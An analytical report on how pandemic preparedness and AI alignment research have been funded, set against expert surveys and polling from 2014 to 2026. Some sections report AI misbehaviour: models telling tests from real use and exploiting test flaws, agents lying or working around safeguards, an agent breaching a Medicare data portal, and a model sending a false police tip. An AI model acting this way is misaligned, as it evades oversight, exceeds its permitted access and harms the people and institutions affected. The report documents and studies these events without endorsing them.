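In 2014 Ebola killed thousands of people in West Africa and infected a handful in the United States. President Barack Obama requested $6.2 billion that November (about $8.4 billion in 2025 dollars), and Congress appropriated $5.4 billion in December. About $400 million, or 7 per cent, went to research through the NIH and BARDA. Most of the money paid for the response in Africa and for strengthening health services there and in the United States. Gallup's *Ebola Ranks Among Americans' Top Three Healthcare Concerns*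 reported that 17 per cent named the disease as a healthcare concern, weeks after the peak of the American scare. Gallup predicted that concern would fade unless more people caught the virus on American soil. By 2018 less than 0.5 per cent named any virus.

Some of the Ebola money was available for five years, but the government began using it for the next emergency long before that period ended. In 2016, while Congress argued over funding for the Zika virus, the White House moved $510 million of the Ebola money to the Zika response.

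Ebola also exposed a gap between early research and licensed vaccines. Fauci had told the Senate in 2005 that an Ebola vaccine was in human trials. When the epidemic began nine years later, no country had licensed one. Early research had continued, but few companies or agencies would pay for large trials of a vaccine against a rare disease of poor countries. In 2017, several governments and charities founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to fill this funding gap, with an initial $460 million (about $600 million in 2025 dollars).

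Meanwhile, total US federal spending on health security fell by nearly $800 million in fiscal 2017, to an estimated $12.9 billion, according to Watson and Watson's *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (2017). That total included spending on nuclear and chemical threats, and only about a tenth was specifically for pandemic influenza and new infections. Watson and Watson warned the incoming administration that many programmes had lost money over the previous decade despite support from both parties.

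### The research that was ready in 2020

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the NIH and Moderna had settled on a vaccine design, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. They could move so fast because earlier research had solved two problems.

The first concerned the target, the spike protein that a coronavirus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell. The most useful antibodies recognise its shape before fusion, but a spike made in the laboratory tends to change to the later shape. In 2013 researchers at the NIH showed that a vaccine against a different virus, RSV, worked much better if they locked the corresponding protein in its early shape. Barney Graham, Jason McLellan, Andrew Ward and their colleagues then turned to the coronavirus that causes MERS, a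 deadly disease first identified in 2012. In 2017 they reported that replacing two of the spike's building blocks with proline, a stiffer one, kept it in its early shape. Moderna and Pfizer's partner BioNTech both used this change in their COVID-19 vaccines.

The other problem was delivering messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making proteins. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for the spike, so manufacturers can switch to a new virus by changing the sequence. But cells reacted to the injected RNA as foreign and became inflamed. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman, at the University of Pennsylvania, showed that altering one of the RNA's building blocks largely prevented this. Researchers also had to find fatty particles that could carry the fragile molecule into cells. The Pentagon's research agency awarded Moderna up to $25 million in 2013, and BARDA awarded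 it up to $125 million in 2016 for work on Zika.

*US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani et al., 2023) reports that American agencies put at least $337 million (at least $400 million in 2025 dollars) into research that led to the vaccines before the pandemic. BARDA and the Pentagon, which both had biodefence budgets, provided nearly two-thirds of it and the NIH provided the rest. From 2020 to early 2022 the government spent another $31.6 billion, 92 per cent of it on doses and 7 per cent on clinical trials. The research done before the pandemic therefore accounted for about 1 per cent of the total.

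That 1 per cent accounts for only part of what the vaccines achieved. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, but many of the doses were of other types, including the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine, which worked without the proline change. Large pre-approval purchases also let companies build factories before their trials had finished. But the earlier research probably saved months when thousands of people were dying every day, and that alone would have been worth many times $337 million.

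Very little of the crucial work came out of a plan for a coronavirus pandemic. The protein research grew out of studies of RSV and HIV, and Karikó spent years failing to win grants. Research that did depend on alarm about coronaviruses suffered when the alarm passed. SARS killed nearly 800 people in 2003, and by 2016 a Texas team led by Peter Hotez had a vaccine against it ready for human trials but could not find anyone to pay for them. Fauci's 2005 argument that knowledge gained from one pathogen invariably applies to others proved a better guide than any list of expected threats.

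Research did not help much in the first months of the emergency. The CDC's early test kits were faulty, hospitals ran short of masks, and health departments that had lost staff for a decade could not trace infections fast enough. These failures occurred in the programmes that Congress had cut most.

### After COVID-19

In November 2020, 69 per cent of Americans told Gallup that COVID-19 or another virus was the most urgent health problem. No issue had scored higher since Gallup began asking. A year later the figure was 47 per cent, according to Gallup's *COVID-19 Still Widely Named as Biggest U.S. Health Problem* (2021). In Research!America's *What would you say is the single most important health issue*, a separate survey with different wording, the share choosing COVID-19 fell from 51.6 per cent in 2021 to 10.8 per cent in 2023 and 3.7 per cent in 2025. By November 2025, the cost of care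 again topped Gallup's list, at 29 per cent.

The Biden administration tried to act before attention faded. In September 2021 it published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years (about $78 billion in 2025 dollars), mostly on vaccines, treatments and tests that could be ready within months of an outbreak. It wanted the first $15 billion or more to come from a large social spending bill, but the House cut this to a few billion and the bill then died in the Senate. In March 2022 the administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years, including $12.1 billion for the NIH, but Congress did not fund the request.

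That December, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which created a White House office for pandemic policy but no large new fund. Regular budgets rose modestly. In fiscal 2024, BARDA received $1.0 billion, BioShield $825 million and the national stockpile $980 million. BARDA's budget was about 80 per cent higher than in 2012 after inflation, so the pandemic did raise preparedness funding, though by far less than the administration had proposed.

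The table lists the main sums. The polling column gives the share of Americans who named the danger as the country's most urgent health problem.

| Event | Money and its status | In 2025 dollars | Polling before, during and after | How long the money lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism plans, 1999 | Health department: $158 million being spent; $230 million requested for fiscal 2000 | About $305 million; $430 million | Not among the answers in 2000 | Until the much larger budgets of 2002 replaced it |
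| Anthrax letters, 2001 | NIH research: $1.5 billion appropriated for fiscal 2003 | About $2.6 billion | None in 2000; 22% in 2001; 1% in 2002 | More than a decade, with a gradual decline |
| BioShield, 2004 | $5.6 billion appropriated | About $9 billion | Bioterrorism under 0.5% in 2004 | Ten years, with about $2 billion moved elsewhere |
| Bird flu, 2005 | $7.1 billion requested; $6.1 billion appropriated | About $11.7 billion; $10 billion | 2% in 2004; 10% in 2005; negligible in 2006 | Two emergency laws |
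| Swine flu, 2009 | $7.7 billion appropriated | About $11.5 billion | 16% in 2009; negligible in 2010 | One emergency law |
| Ebola, 2014 | $6.2 billion requested; $5.4 billion appropriated | About $8.4 billion; $7.3 billion | 17% in 2014; all viruses under 0.5% in 2018 | Up to five years, with some moved to Zika |
| COVID-19, 2020 | $31.6 billion spent on mRNA vaccines | About $38 billion | Under 0.5% in 2018; 69% in 2020; 47% in 2021 | About two years |
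| Preparedness plan, 2022 | $88.2 billion requested; package not appropriated | About $97 billion | COVID-19 falling in every poll | Never began |

Other governments were not much more generous. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that poorer countries needed an extra $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022 to help meet that need, awarded $885 million in its first two rounds. It pays for surveillance, laboratories and health workers, not for vaccine development. Also in 2022, CEPI asked donors for $3.5 billion and raised about $1.5 billion at its main conference.

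The second Trump administration cancelled research as well as preparedness work. In March 2025 it ended a network of centres developing antiviral drugs against possible pandemic viruses, to which the NIH had committed $577 million in 2022. In May it cancelled awards to Moderna worth $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic strains. On 5 August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. He argued that mRNA vaccines failed to protect effectively against infections such as COVID-19 and flu. Most specialists rejected this, since trials and later studies had shown strong protection against severe illness. His department had meanwhile put $500 million into an older approach based on whole inactivated viruses, although most vaccine specialists considered mRNA the fastest approach.

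The WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of talks. It commits them to improve prevention and share vaccines more fairly, but does not require any country to contribute a fixed sum. The member states left the hardest part, how to share samples of dangerous germs and the profits from them, to an annex that they had to finish before countries could sign. The agreement takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The United States took no part in the final talks and left the WHO in January 2026.

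American budgets for 2026 were less bleak than these decisions suggest. The administration had proposed ending the hospital preparedness grants and cutting the NIH by about 40 per cent. Early in 2026, Congress instead kept the NIH's total budget roughly level. This protects the institution but does not restore the cancelled projects, and the administration still has wide influence over which research the NIH and BARDA support.

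### Why a million deaths did not secure the money

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and specialists still agree that another pandemic will come, but the proposals of 2021 and 2022 did not produce lasting funding. This suggests that expert agreement and a disaster are not enough to secure it.

Part of the explanation is how Congress spends. It paid for most of these responses with emergency laws, which add money outside the normal budget and don't set funding for the following year. Preparedness programmes then have to compete with everything else for money. The 2001 research money lasted longer because Congress put it into the NIH's regular budget, where each year's debate began from the previous year's sum. By March 2022, Congress had spent more than $4 trillion on the economy and the COVID-19 response, and many Republicans wanted to know how that money had been used before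 voting for more. That month, party leaders dropped a further $15.6 billion for the response because they could not agree on how to offset it.

Fading attention was also a reason, but it cannot be the only one. The research budget of 2003 came after bioterrorism had fallen to 1 per cent in the polls, while the plan of September 2021 failed when nearly half the public still considered COVID-19 the top health problem. Both parties had supported biodefence, but they were divided over COVID-19. By November 2020, 81 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans named COVID-19 or another virus as the most urgent health problem. Arguments over lockdowns, school closures and compulsory vaccination followed, and many voters came to see the agencies asking for money as part of what had gone wrong.

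Specialists expected another pandemic but disagreed over whether COVID-19 had begun in a market or a laboratory. A laboratory origin would support Ebright's 2002 argument that more research on dangerous viruses might increase the risk. Even when specialists agree about a danger, they may disagree about which remedy to fund, and opponents of a budget can attack the remedy without denying the danger.

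Public attention and funding can last, as they did for AIDS. In 1987 about two-thirds of Americans named it the top health problem, and it led Gallup's list until 2000. The NIH reserved roughly a tenth of its budget for AIDS research from the early 1990s until 2015. People kept dying of AIDS every year, and patients organised, learned the science and lobbied for particular trials. The people who would benefit from preparing for the next pandemic do not yet know who they are, and they have no single budget to defend. Watson and Watson noted in 2017 that neither Congress nor the White House budget office officially tracked total health security spending, so a cut to one programme in one department could pass almost unnoticed.

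## What AI researchers and the public think about AI risk, 2014–2026

Doctors could agree in 1992 that new diseases would emerge, because they always had, but AI researchers have no past catastrophe to reason from. To agree about the danger from misaligned AI, specialists would have to settle whether it could cause severe harm, how likely that is, when it might happen and which research would help.

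### Could misaligned AI cause severe harm?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily stop should be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a machine much more capable than people could resist correction while pursuing a badly chosen goal. The same year Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, summed up the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Neither Bostrom nor Russell could point to a system that had done this on a dangerous scale.

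Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, reported that the specialists they surveyed put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three. Only 170 people answered, and many came from conferences on the theory of AI, where interest in such questions was unusually high.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has since led a much larger survey, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. Of the respondents, 58 per cent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines one day outperform people at every task. In the same survey, 54 per cent called Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or among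 the most important problems in the field. In another survey, of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

A University College London (UCL) survey of 4,260 AI researchers, conducted in June and July 2024, gives a very different impression. Only 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about how people will use it.

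But respondents had to pick one worry. The most common choice, malicious use, drew only 11 per cent, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Someone who worries most about misinformation may still think extinction has a 5 per cent chance. The two surveys are compatible if many researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe but few consider that their main worry.

### How likely is it?

Grace's team asked about extinction in several ways and randomly assigned each respondent only one of the three most direct versions. The last row of the table shows the more general question, which went to nearly everyone.

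| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines come to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

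The second row is higher than the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Spelling out a scenario probably made it seem more likely, which suggests that many respondents had no firm estimate in mind.

They also disagreed widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculated that the middle 90 per cent of the 1,321 answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

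Critics also doubt that Grace's respondents represent the field. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also gave a median of 5 per cent.

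That is a good answer to the charge that people already deeply worried about AI produced the result, but a weaker one to Dietterich's complaint about wording, because wording most easily influences people who have hardly thought about the question.

Neither large survey reached most of the field. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15 per cent for its own survey and 4 per cent for UCL's, while O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, report 7.6 per cent for theirs. The team sent 99,516 invitations. The 7.6 per cent rate counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, and the 4 per cent rate counts the 4,260 whose answers the team used.

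Results from smaller groups show how much estimates can depend on who is surveyed. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities, surveyed before a meeting in February 2026, gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent on a question similar to Grace's.

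The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked about smaller disasters in the near future. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise. In late 2025, 272 participants rated 24 risks in their areas of expertise. On average they estimated about a 17 per cent chance that misalignment would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures, and 9 per cent if they took practical, cost-effective ones. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction. When the experts each chose their three greatest concerns, no risk received more than 27 per cent, which Saeri and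 colleagues describe as "dispersion rather than consensus".

### When might it happen?

Grace also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of this typically said 17, while those who estimated its probability by fixed dates gave answers that implied 34. Both figures were below the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the expected date had moved closer within about a year.

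In the UCL survey, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. The researchers did not define AGI. Among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI was 2033.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of an expert panel what percentage of their fellow members would say, by 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 per cent. Critics pointed out that this is not a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected its report, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

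These differences affect what a funder should pay for, because a research programme that needs fifteen years is of little use to someone who expects such machines in five.

### Which research would help?

In Grace's 2023 survey, 70 per cent of respondents thought that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Her broad definition covered work on making algorithms easier to interpret, formal checks of software, policy research and long-term existential risks. Fifty-seven per cent thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today. Researchers can therefore want more safety research without wanting much more alignment research.

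Specialists who work on alignment have many candidate approaches but no agreed ranking of them. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe alignment as an open scientific problem. They list efforts to examine the inner workings of models, use some AI systems to supervise others, monitor models' written reasoning, and build systems that make predictions without pursuing goals. They call the study of how to control a possibly misaligned system "nascent". British factory inspectors in 1930 had a much easier problem, because they already knew to tell manufacturers to suppress the dust.

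Some researchers would spend the money elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Their dissent is therefore mostly about how the danger would develop and how to respond, and less about whether AI can do harm.

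### Statements and assessments

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence urging the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

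*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the statement as evidence of "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It also cites Grace's finding that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. This evidence shows that many eminent people are worried, but it is weaker evidence of a consensus, because the signatories chose themselves, the statement gives no cause or probability, and 38 per cent is a minority.

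In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio signed this one too. The signatories wanted the restriction first and made scientific and public agreement the condition for lifting it, which reverses the linear model.

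The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a formal assessment. Governments commissioned it after their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the second edition appeared in February 2026. Bengio chaired a writing team of more than 30 people, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait may leave society exposed.

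In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and his colleagues report growing experimental evidence that models can tell tests from real use and can exploit flaws in the tests. They conclude that current systems pose no immediate risk of escaping control, and that there is not yet enough evidence to show whether today's behaviour would grow into such a risk. They tell policymakers to prepare for a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". The National Academy of Sciences was closer to agreement on CFCs in 1976, when it named them as a cause of ozone loss and estimated how large the loss would be.

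People with very different views of the danger worked on one account of the evidence, though contributors did not have to endorse every line. Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan and Dietterich were senior advisers.

### Could a conference organise consensus?

Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that summarising evidence is not enough. He believes nobody runs a process for bringing AI researchers to agreement, and that NeurIPS should start one. NeurIPS is the field's largest conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024.

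Bommasani takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, who debate in working groups and seek agreement without voting. When they can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to probabilities. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto changes that misstate the science. Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS try three cheap experiments: a working group that meets all year, a special category for papers that build consensus, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

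He expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's business, and replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers and has often widened its scope. He expects others to say that the field is too divided, since some experts have predicted that AI would replace all human labour by 2027 while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it.

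Two further problems are harder to dismiss. The AI industry helps fund NeurIPS and employs many attendees, so outsiders might distrust the conference's verdict. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. He also concedes that seeking consensus can push out extreme possibilities, because experts agree most easily about the expected case. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a process like the IPCC's might work worst on those risks, which matter most for alignment.

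His own examples don't address that question. He would start with the questions of which tests of AI models are trustworthy and which models are risky enough to regulate. Experts could agree on tests years before they agree on the risk of extinction, and that agreement could be enough to justify funding better tests.

Another obstacle is that AI changes too fast for consensus to build over decades, as it did on climate change. An essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence points out that Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. Researchers at METR, which measures AI capabilities, ran a trial on whether AI tools made programmers faster. When they tried to repeat it with newer tools, participants dropped out or changed their tasks because they did not want to work without AI. The essay is still cautiously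 hopeful, because each new model also produces evidence, and there are now thousands of public examples of AI agents lying or working around safeguards, which used to be speculation.

### Worry, priority and money

Public worry rose sharply in 2023. In December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, 38 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them more concerned than excited. The figure was 52 per cent in August 2023 and 50 per cent in June 2025.

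*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement when YouGov put it to them that July. Agreeing with a ready-made statement takes little conviction, and this one gained authority by mentioning pandemics and wars.

Polls give conflicting results on public concern about losing control of AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe concern as steady at around 60 per cent in various polls. The Seismic Foundation, a campaign group where two of them work, has also reported a fall from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Differences in wording may account for some of the gap, but neither result is evidence of growing concern about loss of control.

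AI also ranks low among people's priorities. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

Large majorities in the United States and Britain support regulating AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development, and 89 per cent of people in Britain have said they want an independent regulator with real powers. Neither question mentioned research or asked people to give up anything else to pay for it, so the results provide almost no evidence about whether the public would pay for alignment research.

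### What warnings of catastrophe do

Some researchers feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing them news headlines about different effects of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms.

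In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about various AI harms. On an index out of 100, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the low score for extinction does not mean that they were indifferent to AI.

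Trippenbach and colleagues got a similar ranking when they tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and extinction had the least in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

The anti-nuclear film *The Day After*, which frightened American audiences in 1983, does not fit this explanation easily. Its proponents reply that many viewers still remembered bombed cities. That seems plausible, though they want to mobilise the public and had a practical interest in finding a message that works. Two studies using different methods agree on the order, which is better evidence than either study alone.

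### Were the incidents of 2026 focusing events?

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached an Australian portal for Medicare data. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026).

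*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that the company's Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam.

These events were poor examples of focusing events. They did little harm, there were many of them, and the public learned of them months later from company reports. There was also no picture to show on television, like NASA's images of the ozone hole.

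A fair test would compare answers to the same poll question before and after September 2026. The Pew, Gallup and Seismic figures were all collected earlier, so they supply only the first half of the comparison. Political action is easier to compare:

| | Before September 2026 | September to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Washington set up a voluntary framework for access to new models in June | Australia planned tougher rules after the Medicare breach |
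| Companies | Voluntary safety frameworks | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations |
| Campaigners | About 300 people at the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, in February | Non-profits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers in November to block work on the most advanced models |

The Australian response is the clearest effect of an incident, and it concerned regulation. The American lawsuit is harder to attribute to an incident. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reported that the plaintiffs relied on consumer-protection law and on company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity, which go back years.

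A teenager's death seems to have affected the public more directly than the agent incidents did. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that the teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The victim was a named person with a family, and parents could imagine the same happening to them. On this evidence, the agent incidents influenced one government and some companies, and may have influenced specialists, but have not yet visibly affected the public.

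### Dating the four developments

Two of the dates depend on which danger we mean. By the spring of 2026, people in 49 American states had formed more than 800 groups to oppose data centres, and in 2025 local opposition had stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction. This is large-scale public demand, but the protesters were angry about water, electricity bills and noise, and their success would not make an AI system any more likely to do what its developers intend.

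| Development | Best date | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible warning | 2014 | Bostrom and Russell described a specific harm and how it would come about | Wiener had made the central argument in 1960, and in 2014 nobody had experimental evidence |
| Expert agreement | None by December 2026 | Researchers' estimates of extinction in 2023 ran from 0 to 100 per cent, and the 2026 assessment leaves the likelihood of losing control open | Hundreds of leading figures signed the 2023 statement, and most researchers surveyed that year saw at least a small chance of catastrophe |
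| Public concern | 2023 | The share of Americans more concerned than excited rose from 38 to 52 per cent in eight months | Pew asked about AI in daily life, and worry about losing control may have fallen since |
| Public demand about AI in general | 2025 | Local campaigns stopped or delayed large data centres | Campaigners were mostly defending their towns, and few mentioned the behaviour of AI systems |
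| Public demand about misaligned AI | None on a substantial scale by December 2026 | The largest protest drew about 300 people | The November 2026 lawsuit asked a court to stop the most advanced development outright |

The lawsuit is the entry most likely to change. A few organisations brought it, so it is not yet evidence that many people are acting on a fear of misaligned AI. If large numbers of people join it or campaign for it, public demand will appear to have begun in November 2026, while specialists still disagreed about how likely the harm was.

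## Who pays for alignment research, and how much, 2014–2026

Global spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017 (about $12 million in 2025 dollars), according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate quoted in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. In August 2026, one American grant-maker committed about thirty times as much. Most of the traceable growth came from private donors, who did not wait for AI researchers to agree on how dangerous misaligned AI is.

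Funders use "AI safety" to cover alignment research along with testing, standards, computer security, policy work and training for new researchers, so their totals nearly always overstate spending on alignment. These totals also mix promises, signed grants and money already paid. Sums from 2024 onwards are close enough to 2025 dollars to need no adjustment for inflation.

### The first decade

Elon Musk paid for much of the first sizeable round of grants. In January 2015, the year after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, he promised $10 million (about $14 million in 2025 dollars) to the Future of Life Institute. The institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams that summer.

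Open Philanthropy, which also funded Robock's work on nuclear winter, later became the largest donor. An analysis cited by Longterm Wiki puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million between 2017 and 2024, or 12 per cent of all its giving. The organisation, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training in 2024. If both counts cover the same kinds of grant, about half of the 2017–2024 total came in 2024.

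In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. Later in 2023, several AI developers and charities set up a joint AI Safety Fund with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

### What donors gave in 2025 and 2026

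The fullest list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which is current as of 1 November. Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public, describes many of the figures as best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | AI safety, security and training, with some work on other catastrophic risks |
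| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Biological and computer security, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | AI safety, mostly through advice to other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Misuse, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare; the 2026 figure includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | Safety and governance, mainly in Asia and Europe |
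| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly extinction risk from AI, including efforts to restrict AI |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million | General AI safety grants |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic safety research |
| Four smaller funders | About $7 million | About $33 million | Individuals and new organisations |
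| Sum of the rows | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion | |

Both sums are somewhat too high, because some money appears twice. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and contributed to Lightcone Commons. Adding grantees' announcements to the table would cause more double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, for example, describes commitments to one research group from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

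The 2026 column is also a forecast of commitments, and grantees will spend much of that money later. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone. Its recent grants include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is less certain. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients.

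Few of these funders say how much of their money goes to alignment research. If the share is between a quarter and three-quarters, donors gave roughly $140 million to $425 million for it in 2025 and will commit $460 million to $1.4 billion in 2026. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the total in both years, so the uncertainty comes mainly from not knowing how it divides its money between research, security and training. The range excludes AI companies' own alignment teams and the running costs of government institutes, either of which could raise it considerably.

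Money reserved for a single alignment problem can be very scarce. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction from people, a problem Bostrom described in 2014. In its first round, it awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

Even so, AI safety funding meets the tenfold test for a large research budget. The 2025 total is nearly fifty times the 2017 estimate after adjusting for inflation, and both figures use a broad definition of AI safety. Coefficient's 2024 commitments alone were about 14 times the 2017 total, so the budget was large by 2024. Funding reached this level without expert agreement and before any large-scale public demand over misaligned AI. But the 2017 baseline was very low, and the money is private, so this growth does not show that a legislature would increase funding under the same conditions.

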